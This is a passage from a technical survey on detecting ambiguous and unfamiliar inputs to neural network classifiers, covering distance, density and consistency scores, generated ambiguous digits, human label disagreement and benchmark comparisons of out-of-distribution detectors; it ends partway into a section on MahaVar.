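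Other measures of typicality do not assume that each class forms one Gaussian. One is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, ‖z − z_(k)‖, which requires only the stored training representations and a choice of k. It works for clusters of any shape, but it rates members of rare classes as less typical because their neighbours are farther away. As few as k junk training images in an otherwise empty region can also make inputs there look typical.

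A mixture density, Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), sums weighted Gaussians, one per cluster, each with its own covariance. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a detector for image classifiers, combines such a density with the entropy of the classifier's output. Estimating a covariance matrix for each class requires many examples, because in 512 dimensions each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

Possibilistic membership changes fuzzy c-means so that the memberships no longer have to add up to one:

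t_c(z) = 1 / (1 + (d_c² / η_c)^(1/(m−1)))

The constant η_c is the squared distance at which membership in cluster c falls to one half, so the method needs an estimate of each cluster's width. With m = 2 and η_c = 2 for both example clusters, the midpoint (0, 0) has a membership of 0.18 in each, while (0, 8) has 0.03 in each. An outlier can thus have low membership in every cluster, which is impossible in fuzzy c-means. However, an input in a wide gap between two clusters also has low membership in both, and then only the ratio of the two memberships shows that it is midway between them.

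### Comparing an input with its neighbours

A detector can also look at the labels of the training examples around an input. If n_c of its k nearest neighbours belong to class c, their disagreement is

1 − max_c n_c / k

An image with six 4s and four 9s among its ten nearest neighbours scores 0.4. Computing the score requires labelled training data, and labelling errors can make an ordinary input seem ambiguous. An outlier above the left cluster scores zero because all its nearest neighbours, though far away, are in that cluster.

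The trust score and the silhouette compare distances instead of counting labels:

trust = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The trust score usually uses the distance from the input to the nearest training example of each class, after a filter has removed isolated examples. For the silhouette, a is the input's average distance to the members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the closest other cluster.

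If we replace these distances with distances to the cluster centres, only the ratio ρ of the smallest distance to the second smallest matters. When the predicted class is the nearest one, the trust score is 1/ρ and the silhouette is 1 − ρ. With two clusters and m = 2, the larger share in fuzzy c-means is 1/(1 + ρ²). The points (−0.5, 0) and (−3, 6) both have a ρ of 0.71, so none of the three scores separates the inner edge of the cluster from the outlier above it.

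However, a trust score below 1 shows that the network has predicted a class that isn't the closest one, which the other two scores don't show. For example, the network may classify an image as a 9 when its representation is closer to the 4s. A collapsed network predicts the class with the nearest mean in its last hidden layer, so such disagreements are more likely when the distances come from an earlier layer.

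### Varying the model and the input

The scores so far describe one position in one network. In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) test whether the answer stays the same after small changes to the model or the input. They train n models with nearly equal accuracy and create p versions of each input, including the original. To make each new version, they pick one of the input's ten nearest training examples, whatever its class, and move the input a random fraction of the way towards it. Each model then classifies every version, which produces a table with p rows and n columns.

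They measure agreement in this table with Gwet's AC1, a statistic developed for comparing human raters:

AC1 = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs of raters that agree, averaged over all questions. With two possible answers, the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the first option's share of all answers. *Model-space consistency* treats the models as raters and the versions of the input as questions. *Feature-space consistency* swaps the two roles. With more than two classes, Singh and colleagues compute a pair of scores for each class against all the others.

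Suppose ten models classify 100 versions of a hastily written digit as 4 or 9. If five models always answer 4 and five always answer 9, 20 of the 45 pairs of models agree on each version. Model-space consistency is (0.44 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.11, while feature-space consistency is 1, because no model ever changes its answer. The models have learned different boundaries in this region, and Singh and colleagues recommend collecting more labels there.

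If all ten models instead classify the same 50 versions as 4 and the other 50 as 9, the scores are 1 for the models and −0.01 for the input. The models all draw the same boundary, and it runs through the digit's neighbourhood. When Singh and colleagues found this pattern in data on heart failure risk, they recommended clinician review over retraining the model. The researchers suggest checking the labels and class definitions when both scores are low, as they were for wines with middling quality ratings, about which human tasters may well disagree.

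In their experiments, accuracy averaged 0.91 where both scores were high and was near chance elsewhere. However, the two scores had no clear advantage over a simpler measure, the average agreement between models on the original input, for choosing which inputs to abstain on. They did better on 11 of 17 real datasets and worse on 6, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. On MNIST they did clearly worse. The average accuracy over all levels of abstention was 0.910 for RAD, 0.965 for simple agreement and 0.862 for a random order.

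All these models were decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, so it is still unclear how well RAD works for neural networks. RAD also takes a lot of computation, since running 25 models on 100 versions of an input requires 2,500 predictions. It would probably miss an outlier such as (−3, 6). Models whose boundaries run near the vertical axis would all assign this point to the left cluster, along with any version made by moving it towards its nearest neighbours.

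### Detectors trained on bad inputs

Instead of choosing a formula, one can train a detector on examples of inputs that the network got wrong or should have rejected. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, proposes a measure that combines an input's position relative to the decision boundaries with its position relative to the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the training representations z_i and every straight line between them. The distance from an input to the hull is

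h(z) = min ‖z − Σ_i a_i z_i‖, where every a_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i a_i = 1

The boundary and the hull together suit this problem well. In the five-point example, (0, 0) and (0, 8) both lie on the boundary, but (0, 0) is inside the hull and (0, 8) is far outside it. The hull also handles widely separated clusters, because their midpoint stays inside it. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, though, nearly every new ordinary input falls at least slightly outside the hull, so a detector has to measure how far outside an input is, not just whether it is outside.

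One version of the measure uses a formula and needs no examples of bad inputs, while another is trained on them. Yousefzadeh claims in the abstract that the measure may detect a considerable portion of mistakes on ordinary, adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. But the draft's results section contains only a note that results will follow, and he had posted no later version by January 2026. The idea is plausible, but there is no published evidence that the measure detects these mistakes.

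Gorbett and Blanchard report results for a different learned detector in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*. They trained a linear classifier on the values in the last hidden layer and the sorted output probabilities to separate correctly processed images from bad ones, which were misclassified, corrupted, adversarial or OOD. For a CIFAR-10 network, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.969 on all four kinds together, compared with 0.925 for confidence alone. Its advantage was largest for bad images with a confidence above 0.99999, where it scored 0.922 and confidence scored 0.513, close to chance.

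For ordinary misclassified images, the detector raised the AUROC only from 0.930 to 0.939, and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it did slightly worse than confidence. Its performance also depended on which bad inputs were in its training set. When Gorbett and Blanchard left out one type of adversarial image, the AUROC for that type fell from 0.999 to 0.822. When they left out the misclassified images, the AUROC for those was 0.863, lower than confidence had achieved without any training. A learned detector can therefore supplement the other scores when the likely failures are known in advance, but a high average AUROC is weak evidence of how well it will detect new kinds of failure.

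### Layers, clusters and dimensions

The same input can look typical in one layer and unusual in another. The last hidden layer keeps mainly the features that separate the training classes, so it is the natural place to measure relative membership. But the features lost before that layer may be the ones that show an input is unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis scores from earlier layers were often better at detecting unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on photographed house numbers, combining all layers raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984.

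Combining layers requires a weight for each one. Lee and colleagues learned the weights from validation images, which *Igeood* (2022) describes as a mixture of familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. However, Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune their method without OOD data.

One cluster per class is a sensible starting point, but a class can contain several. If the two example clusters are both 7s, one written with a crossbar and one without, their class mean is (0, 0). This point is in the middle of the empty gap between the two styles, yet it would get the best possible typicality score. Fitting two clusters solves this. Fitting too many can split a single group of similar 7s, so that ordinary images fall between its parts and look ambiguous. Adding up the shares of all clusters with the same label prevents this false alarm, because an image split between clusters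 of 7s is still counted as a 7.

Some networks don't form clear clusters. Fraunhofer's *Is it all a cluster game?* compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without class labels. The networks trained with labels formed distinct clusters, and distances to the individual clusters worked well. The one trained without labels formed overlapping clusters, and the distance to one overall centre was competitive. Relative membership is harder to interpret when clusters overlap, because there may be no gap between them for an input to fall in.

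In high dimensions, members of a cluster typically lie far from its centre. In a Gaussian cluster with 512 dimensions and unit variance, the squared distance of a member from the centre averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Almost every member is therefore between 21 and 24 away from the centre, and an input exactly at the centre would be very unusual. If an input lies midway between two such clusters whose centres are 6 apart, and varies normally in the other 511 dimensions, its expected squared distance from each centre is 520. This is only a quarter of a standard deviation above the average, so typicality can't detect the input, although its relative membership is still 0.50. The two-dimensional example therefore makes gaps look easier to detect than they are in high dimensions.

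Another difficulty is that the covariance matrix Σ often lacks full rank, as *Igeood* notes. This means that the training representations don't vary at all in some directions, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, ignores those directions, so an input that differs from the training data only in such a direction gets no penalty, however large the difference. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ instead makes even slight differences in those directions count heavily, so the size of the constant needs testing on new ordinary inputs.

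### A detection procedure

1. Choose the last hidden layer for relative membership, and compare typicality there with typicality in one or two earlier layers. If the representations vary greatly in length, test the detector with and without normalisation.

2. Fit one cluster per class to the training representations, and look for classes that consist of several groups. Try more clusters for those classes, and keep the extra clusters only if they describe held-out data better.

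3. For every new input, compute the shares of the clusters and the distance to the nearest one. Keep the two numbers separate. If the clusters are very far apart compared with their width, also compute the distance to the line between the two nearest centres.

4. Set the thresholds on held-out ordinary inputs. Training inputs are unsuitable because networks pack them more tightly than new ones, so a threshold that passes 95% of them may reject many more than 5% of new inputs. A looser threshold needs more data, since with 1,000 held-out inputs a 99.9% threshold depends on a single image. For relative membership, the threshold can come from costs. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as asking a person, the system should ask whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds one in ten. This works only if the shares are accurate, so that about 90% of the answers with a top share of 0.9 are correct.

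5. Check typicality first. If an input is unfamiliar, abstain and pass it to a person without suggesting an answer, because the nearest classes may all be wrong. If it is familiar but ambiguous, ask about the leading candidates: "Is this a 4 or a 9?" A second reader can help if the network has merely put its boundary in a bad place. If the figure itself is ambiguous, only the writer or the surrounding text can settle it. Answer the remaining inputs as usual.

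6. Check the errors separately for ambiguous, unfamiliar and ordinary inputs, using labels from people or a known source and not the detector's own categories. For ambiguous inputs, check whether the plausible classes are among the top answers and whether the probabilities match how often each is right. For unfamiliar inputs, count how many the system answered at all. For ordinary inputs, count both the wrong answers and the unnecessary questions. Then compare the results with those of plain confidence at the same rate of abstention. Realistic proportions matter here. If 10,000 ordinary inputs arrive with 50 unfamiliar ones, a detector that catches all 50 but also flags 5% of the ordinary inputs will send 550 cases to a person, and only one in eleven will be unfamiliar.

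## Ambiguous images: generated tests and human disagreement

Testing whether a detector recognises ambiguous inputs requires enough inputs that really are ambiguous. Ordinary test sets contain few, as Weiss and colleagues found when they searched MNIST. Some researchers therefore generate ambiguous images, while others ask many people to label the same photograph and record how much they disagree.

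### Generating digits between two classes

The usual generator is an autoencoder, which trains two networks together: an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. The compressed images form clusters in a *latent space*. Decoding a point between the clusters of 4s and 9s may produce an image with features of both digits. However, the classifier under test represents images differently, so an image from between two of the autoencoder's clusters may not fall between the classifier's clusters.

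Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, made 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images by mixing the compressed versions of two MNIST digits. A group of existing classifiers labelled the images. Mukhoti and colleagues then used disagreement among the classifiers to remove junk images and entropy to keep a wide range of ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues object that this selection is circular, because a dataset selected by classifier uncertainty may be unusually easy or hard for detectors that rely on the same uncertainty. They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images had labels for only one class.

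Their own method, AmbiGuess, selects images without a classifier. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, because a line from the 0s to the 7s in a space with all ten digits might pass through the 4s. Alongside the encoder and decoder, a discriminator network pushes the two classes into separate Gaussian clusters. In their illustration, the centres are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), as in the five-point example above. AmbiGuess samples points between the clusters, more often from areas where a small step changes the image a lot, so that the images vary.

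The discriminator also gives each image a probability for each of the two classes. For the test set, Weiss and colleagues kept only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the more likely class never had a probability above 0.625. They made 10,000 test images and 20,000 training images for MNIST, and the same numbers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

To check the images, the researchers trained four kinds of network on a mixture of ordinary and generated images. The networks' top two answers were the intended pair for 95% of the new ambiguous digits and 87% of the ambiguous clothing images. The researchers also looked through 300 images from each set. They considered only a few of the digits bad, such as a plain 0 with a barely visible tilted line that had led the discriminator to rate it as a possible 1. Many of the clothing images looked like one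 item laid over another, since few real objects are part shoe and part bag. Nobody outside the team labelled the images, and the researchers left a human experiment to future work.

### What entropy and density detect

Researchers can use the generated digits to test the use of separate measures for relative membership and typicality. Mukhoti and colleagues measure relative membership by the entropy of the output, and typicality by the density of a Gaussian mixture with one component per class. As in the procedure above, their detector checks typicality first, then uses entropy to separate ambiguous inputs from ordinary ones only among those with a high density.

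They argue that a single distance can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. DUQ, an earlier detector, scores inputs by their closeness to the nearest class centre, so it gives an ambiguous input between two centres much the same score as an input far from all of them.

In the main test, a network trained on equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits was also shown pictures of clothes. Entropy separated the ordinary digits from the ambiguous ones, but the clothes received entropies of every size. Density separated the clothes from the digits, although ordinary and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. The clothes stood apart only in a network that limits how strongly each layer can stretch differences between inputs and has shortcuts that carry information past layers. In two older designs without these features, the clothes and digits had similar densities.

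A system that chooses which images a person should label can waste labelling effort if it confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous ones, and added five labels at a time. When they chose the images with the lowest density, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. When they chose those with the highest entropy, accuracy peaked at 50%, because the system kept requesting labels for images that no label could settle. In another experiment, training on more data raised the density of test images but left their entropy about the same, as one would expect if more data reduces unfamiliarity but not ambiguity.

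An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, offers another way to separate the two. The entropy of the ensemble's average answer has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much an ensemble's members disagree. If two networks both assign an image a probability of 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one network is certain of 4 and the other is certain of 9, the entropy of the average is still 0.69, but the mutual information is also 0.69. The first pattern suggests that the image is ambiguous, and the second suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify it.

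Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 detectors on four kinds of difficult image: ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid. The invalid images were clothes shown to a digit classifier or digits shown to a clothing classifier. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind from ordinary images, first for MNIST and then for Fashion-MNIST, averaged over four network designs.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
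|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.72 |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Density within the predicted class | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
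| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Entropy is the best of these detectors for ambiguous images, but Mahalanobis distance is much better for adversarial and invalid ones. The gap between the top two probabilities did no better than entropy here, although it might seem better suited to images between exactly two classes. The autoencoder's error identified clothes among digits almost perfectly but was no better than guessing at identifying digits among clothes. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder that learns to rebuild complicated pictures can also rebuild simple ones.

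They take the low scores of the distance and density detectors on ambiguous images as confirmation that these detectors find only unfamiliar inputs. But a detector that couldn't detect ambiguity would score about 0.5. A score of 0.17 means that the detector rated a random ambiguous digit as more typical than a random ordinary digit 83% of the time. This is probably because the networks had trained on 20,000 ambiguous digits from the same generators, and generated digits may well vary less than handwriting does. With those digits in the training data, the region between two digits was no longer empty. The result therefore doesn't show how a density detector would rate an ambiguous figure if the training data contained nothing like it.

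Both experiments are several years old and used small images and small networks. More recent work has partly changed the question. The consistency scores of Singh and colleagues describe a set of models rather than the data. In their example, ten models all admit one university applicant, but five of them reject another whose grade average is 0.01 lower. Checking only whether the models agree on the first applicant would miss how fragile that agreement is. An applicant whom any expert would admit can still be ambiguous by these scores.

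### A cluster of confusing texts

If ambiguous inputs can look typical, they may form a group of their own. Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *GCUL* that, in networks that sort short messages by emotion, misclassified and ambiguous messages form a compact "confusion cluster" instead of being spread out like random noise. If they are right, a detector could check one region instead of the gap between every pair of classes.

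Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the 11 emotions and collect the training messages that it gets wrong.

2. Group the representations of all the training messages with k-means, which works like fuzzy c-means but assigns each point entirely to its nearest centre. Eleven of the starting centres are the medians of the emotions. The twelfth is the median of all the misclassified messages. The group with the most mixed labels then gets a new label, "uncertain".

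3. Train a second classifier on the 12 labels. When it answers "uncertain", the system passes the message to a person.

On a Kaggle dataset of 106,355 messages, this raised accuracy to 94.98% on the messages the system answered, and the system abstained on 8.49%. A standard language model that answered every message was right on 89.37%. Any sensible rule for abstaining raises accuracy on the remaining inputs, so a fairer comparison is with a confidence threshold that abstains at the same rate. In a test in the paper's appendix that started from a simple classifier with 88.71% accuracy, GCUL reached 98.18% while rejecting 14.48% of messages, and a plain confidence threshold reached 98.12% while rejecting 14.56%. Knowing about the cluster therefore gave almost no advantage over knowing the model's confidence.

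The results on two other datasets were mixed. On one with six emotions, GCUL reached 95.69% accuracy by rejecting 4.95% of messages. Judging by its results, a confidence threshold would reach about 95.0% at the same rejection rate, so GCUL had a small advantage. On GoEmotions, which divides emotions finely, the base classifier was right only 38% of the time, and GCUL improved this by less than half a percentage point at best. Fan and colleagues have a formula that estimates in advance whether their method will help, and it correctly predicted no benefit there. Yet GoEmotions is where one would most expect messages to fit several labels, so the failure is evidence that confusing inputs don't generally gather in one place.

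Higher accuracy would not prove that the cluster exists. The direct evidence for it is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep close neighbours together. Such maps can make groups look tighter and more separate than they are in the original space, which here has 768 dimensions. The clustering step doesn't prove it either, because k-means with a twelfth centre will normally return a twelfth group, and some group always has the most mixed labels. The mathematical analysis assumes a single dominant cluster of errors. In the test on artificial data, Fan and colleagues planted 2,000 points in a confusion region, so the test shows that the method can find such a cluster but not that real data contain one.

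One result does support the claim for the Kaggle data. When Fan and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 20 to 768, the share of rejected messages stayed between 14.4% and 14.5%, as it would if the method kept finding the same distinct group. Reading the rejected messages would show whether they are emotionally ambiguous, wrongly labelled or uninformative. The method can't distinguish these cases because it infers ambiguity from the classifier's mistakes and the mixture of labels, without testing how people read the messages.

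Even a real confusion cluster could lie between the emotions. The median of errors from 11 classes is probably somewhere in the middle of those classes, and a group there would be both compact and in the gap. Deciding between the two interpretations would require measuring the group's distance from each emotion's mean and from the lines between those means.

### Where people disagree

The most direct evidence that an image is ambiguous comes from asking people to classify it. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected human labels for all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They recruited 2,571 online workers, each of whom sorted 200 images into the ten classes, and removed 14 who failed too many checks with obvious images. This left 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, which make up the dataset CIFAR-10H. They chose CIFAR-10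 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide and high, and people disagree more about blurry images than about sharp ones.

People still mostly agreed. An image is truly ambiguous if a second class has some probability, but this is hard to establish from votes because one careless click among 51 gives a wrong class 2% of the vote. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) instead computes a label uncertainty for each image from the human votes and the official label. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, which suggests that the official labels describe most of the set well.

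The same paper trained a range of classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that as accuracy rose, the remaining errors fell on test images with higher label uncertainty. Better models therefore seem to fix the errors on clear images first, leaving a growing share of errors on images that people also find hard. This links errors to human disagreement, but nobody measured where the images lay inside the networks, so an image that people disagree about might sit between two clusters or well inside one.

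A network trained on ambiguous images is nearly always less certain about a similar ambiguous image than about an ordinary one, with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits. But when a network is uncertain about an image from an ordinary test set, ambiguity is much less likely to be the reason. In the MNIST search, the researchers judged only 6% of the most uncertain images to be possibly ambiguous. Both results can hold because truly ambiguous digits are so rare in MNIST that the few clear digits with high entropy easily outnumber them.

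Networks also don't learn to divide their probability as people do if they only ever see one label per image. Peterson and colleagues measured the mismatch as the cross-entropy between the human votes and the network's probabilities:

−Σ p_human(c) log p_model(c)

Lower values mean a closer match, although the minimum is the entropy of the votes, not zero. For the VGG network, extra training with ordinary labels gave a mismatch of 0.54, while extra training with the human votes gave 0.34. Its loss against the official labels was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.20 and 0.21. Training with votes averaged over each category gave 0.42, so part of the improvement came from information about which individual images had divided people, beyond the general similarity between categories such as cats and dogs.

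Training on the votes also improved accuracy. Averaged over eight network designs, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a more distant set, where zebras counted as horses and gazelles as deer. The networks also became far less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right, which made low confidence a better warning sign without any detector that measures position.

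### Which answers count as errors

Generating images lets researchers control how ambiguous an input is meant to be, but the images may also be unfamiliar to the classifier. Weiss and colleagues tested for this by giving the ambiguous images to networks that had trained only on ordinary ones. For digits, the networks' top two answers matched the intended pair 32% of the time, compared with 95% after training on similar images. For clothes, the figures were 14% and 87%. In the collapsed network described earlier, any point midway between two class means has those two classes as its top answers. The networks that had never seen such images therefore probably didn't place most of them midway between the two intended classes, even though the images were between those clusters in the generator.

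Errors on these images therefore can't be attributed to the images lying between the intended clusters. Even after training on similar images, the number of errors depends on the scoring rule. The first-answer accuracy of 53% for digits means an error rate of 47%, but the label was whichever class the discriminator scored higher, even if the scores were 0.51 for 4 and 0.49 for 9. If either intended digit counted as correct, the same answers would give an error rate of at most 5%, because the networks' top two answers were the intended pair for 95% of the images.

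Scoring a model's probabilities against human votes avoids having to choose one correct label. Suppose that 60% of people see a cat in a blurry photograph and 40% see a dog. One model gives the cat 0.6 and the dog 0.4, and another gives the cat 0.99 and the dog 0.01. Both answer "cat", so they have the same accuracy whichever label is official. Cross-entropy with the votes, where lower is better, is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second, which is higher because the second model is overconfident.

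## Unfamiliar inputs: where they land and what tighter clusters do

A photograph of a shoe belongs to no digit class, unlike a hastily written digit, which can belong to two. A digit classifier still computes a representation for the shoe, and the position of that representation determines which detectors can flag it as unfamiliar. Researchers have studied where the representations of such out-of-distribution images fall relative to the learned clusters, and have retrained networks to make those clusters tighter or looser.

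### Four places to land

An unfamiliar image can land inside a cluster, between clusters, near the common centre, or at right angles to all the class means. Each place produces a different pattern of distances, which the table shows for a collapsed network with ten class means, all one unit from the common centre.

| Position | Distance from the common centre | Squared distance to the nearest mean | To the second nearest | To the other eight |
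|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a class mean | 1 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Midway between two means | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| At the common centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit from the centre, at right angles to every mean | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Wang, Qin and colleagues argue in *BootOOD* (2025) that images from categories similar to the known ones tend to lie between clusters. On this view, a network trained on cats and dogs might place a fox between the two. They cite earlier research on blended images in support but don't measure how many real images land between clusters.

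Measurements by Kim and Yoon suggest that unfamiliar inputs are not usually tied between two classes. In their networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images were fairly far from every class mean, with no clear minimum, which looks more like the last two rows of the table than the second. However, averages over thousands of images could hide a minority that were close to two class means. Kim and Yoon also divided every representation by its length before measuring distances, which removes any sign that an image was near the centre.

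Two studies give more direct evidence that unfamiliar images land partly at right angles to the class means. Kim and Yoon calculated the share of each representation's squared length that lies in the directions the class means span. The average share was higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many dimensions as classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) measured the part of each representation outside the main class directions. It used eight specialised image collections, such as tissue slides and satellite photographs, and divided each into known and withheld classes in five ways. With ordinary training, this part was larger on average for unfamiliar images in 38 of the 40 cases. Both results compare averages, so many individual unfamiliar images may still look ordinary by these measures.

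The evidence for the common centre comes mainly from outputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. For cross-entropy, this answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.1, as at the common centre of the collapsed network. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to weaker activations, which make the output depend mostly on the constants that the network adds in each layer.

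This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, under which confidence approaches 1 far from the data, because the theorem concerns images scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues tested shifts such as corrupted photographs and drawings of familiar objects. A constant guess can also have high confidence. If 90% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, the best constant guess is "healthy" with 90% confidence.

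Wang and colleagues also measured the lengths of representations directly and report that, on CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images mostly had shorter representations than familiar ones. But they had trained this network to shorten blends of different classes, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that a detector using length alone had an AUROC of 0.924 on CIFAR-10 but 0.431 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing.

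When an unfamiliar image lands inside a known cluster, researchers call it *feature collapse*. This differs from neural collapse, in which familiar images of the same class move closer together. Mukhoti and colleagues saw something close to feature collapse when two older network designs gave images of clothes and digits similar densities.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the cause with a linear model. Let an input be x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is everything else about the image. The network computes z = Ax, and training penalises large weights. Responding to s would increase the weights without helping to predict y, so the best A responds only to a. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one by a shift δ at right angles to a, then Aδ = 0, so both inputs get the same representation and no score computed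 from z can distinguish them.

Similarly, a tissue-slide classifier's training images all come from the same kind of microscope, so features that distinguish slides from satellite photographs don't help it separate one tissue from another. Real networks don't discard such features completely, as the 38 of 40 cases show. But feature collapse can be almost exact. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, constructed medical and noise images whose representations nearly matched those of ordinary photographs. These constructed images show that the overlap exists, but they don't measure how often natural images fall into it.

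### Detectors on near and far images

Researchers call unfamiliar images *near* or *far* depending on how closely they resemble the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs from CIFAR-100 are near, and photographs of house numbers are usually far. The OpenOOD benchmark specifies which datasets to use and which count as near or far, so that detectors can be compared.

Kim and Yoon tested 17 detectors, including their own, MahaVar, following version 1.5 of this benchmark. The table gives the AUROC for eight of them. The ImageNet columns are averages over three networks, with two near datasets and three far ones. The CIFAR columns combine near and far images.

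| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.748 | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.899 |
| Energy score | 0.668 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.901 |
| Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour | 0.737 | 0.898 | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| ViM | 0.761 | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| NNGuide | 0.774 | 0.924 | 0.807 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.712 | 0.862 | 0.669 | 0.881 |
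| Mahalanobis distance after dividing by length | 0.785 | 0.939 | 0.828 | 0.908 |
| MahaVar | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.838 | 0.911 |

ViM combines the class scores with the part of the representation outside the main directions of the training data. NNGuide weights the energy score by similarity to the nearest training images. On ImageNet, the best detector improved on plain confidence by 0.10 for far images but by only 0.05 for near ones. Using position therefore helps less with near images, which are the most likely to resemble a known class.

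The averages also hide large differences between networks. SCALE and ASH-S, two detectors that adjust the activations before computing a score, performed best on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. On two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, SCALE fell to 0.636 and 0.686, while ASH-S fell to 0.232 and 0.227, which is far worse than guessing.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) examines this dependence on the network. It compares 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on other images. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The unfamiliar images showed scenes, textures and house numbers. The paper sorts them into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images,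 measured with CLIP, a separate model of images and text, rather than by judgement. House numbers fall in the middle group for the CIFAR networks and in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

The paper ranks the scores by how many wrong answers remain among the inputs a system would accept, not by AUROC. For ordinary misclassified images, scores based on the output probabilities did best on both kinds of network. On VGG-13, the energy score and the highest class score before the softmax did best on near images. On far images, NNGuide, CTM and fDBD did best. CTM compares a representation with the class means, and fDBD measures its distance to the decision boundary. These rankings broadly held across three ways of training the confidence estimate.

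fDBD's success at detecting unfamiliar images by their closeness to a boundary is indirect evidence that these images lie nearer to boundaries than familiar ones do. But points near the common centre and points between two clusters both fit that description, so this doesn't show where unfamiliar images land more often.

The transformers had no such order. No detection score was consistently best on near images, while scores that measure how much the main directions of the data fail to reconstruct did well on middle and far images. The transformers were also much less collapsed, with a mismatch between weights and class means of 0.85 to 1.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, even after controlling for accuracy.

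The correlation helps in choosing a detector, but less than the headline result suggests. A model fitted to the VGG-13 results was used to shortlist about eight of the 22 scores for ResNet-18, another convolutional network, based on its collapse measurements. The best score on this shortlist came closer to the best available score than CTM, the strongest single choice, did. On near images, it fell short by 0.93, compared with 2.08 for CTM, a 55% reduction. Part of this reduction comes from comparing the best of eight scores with a single score, since even a random shortlist of the same length had a shortfall of 1.46. On 47 ImageNet models and on the transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as the recommended one. Anyone deploying a network also still has to choose a score from the shortlist.

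### What MahaVar adds to plain distance

MahaVar scores an image by its distance to the nearest class mean and by how much its distances to all the means vary:

score = −min_c d_c + α · Var_c(d_c)

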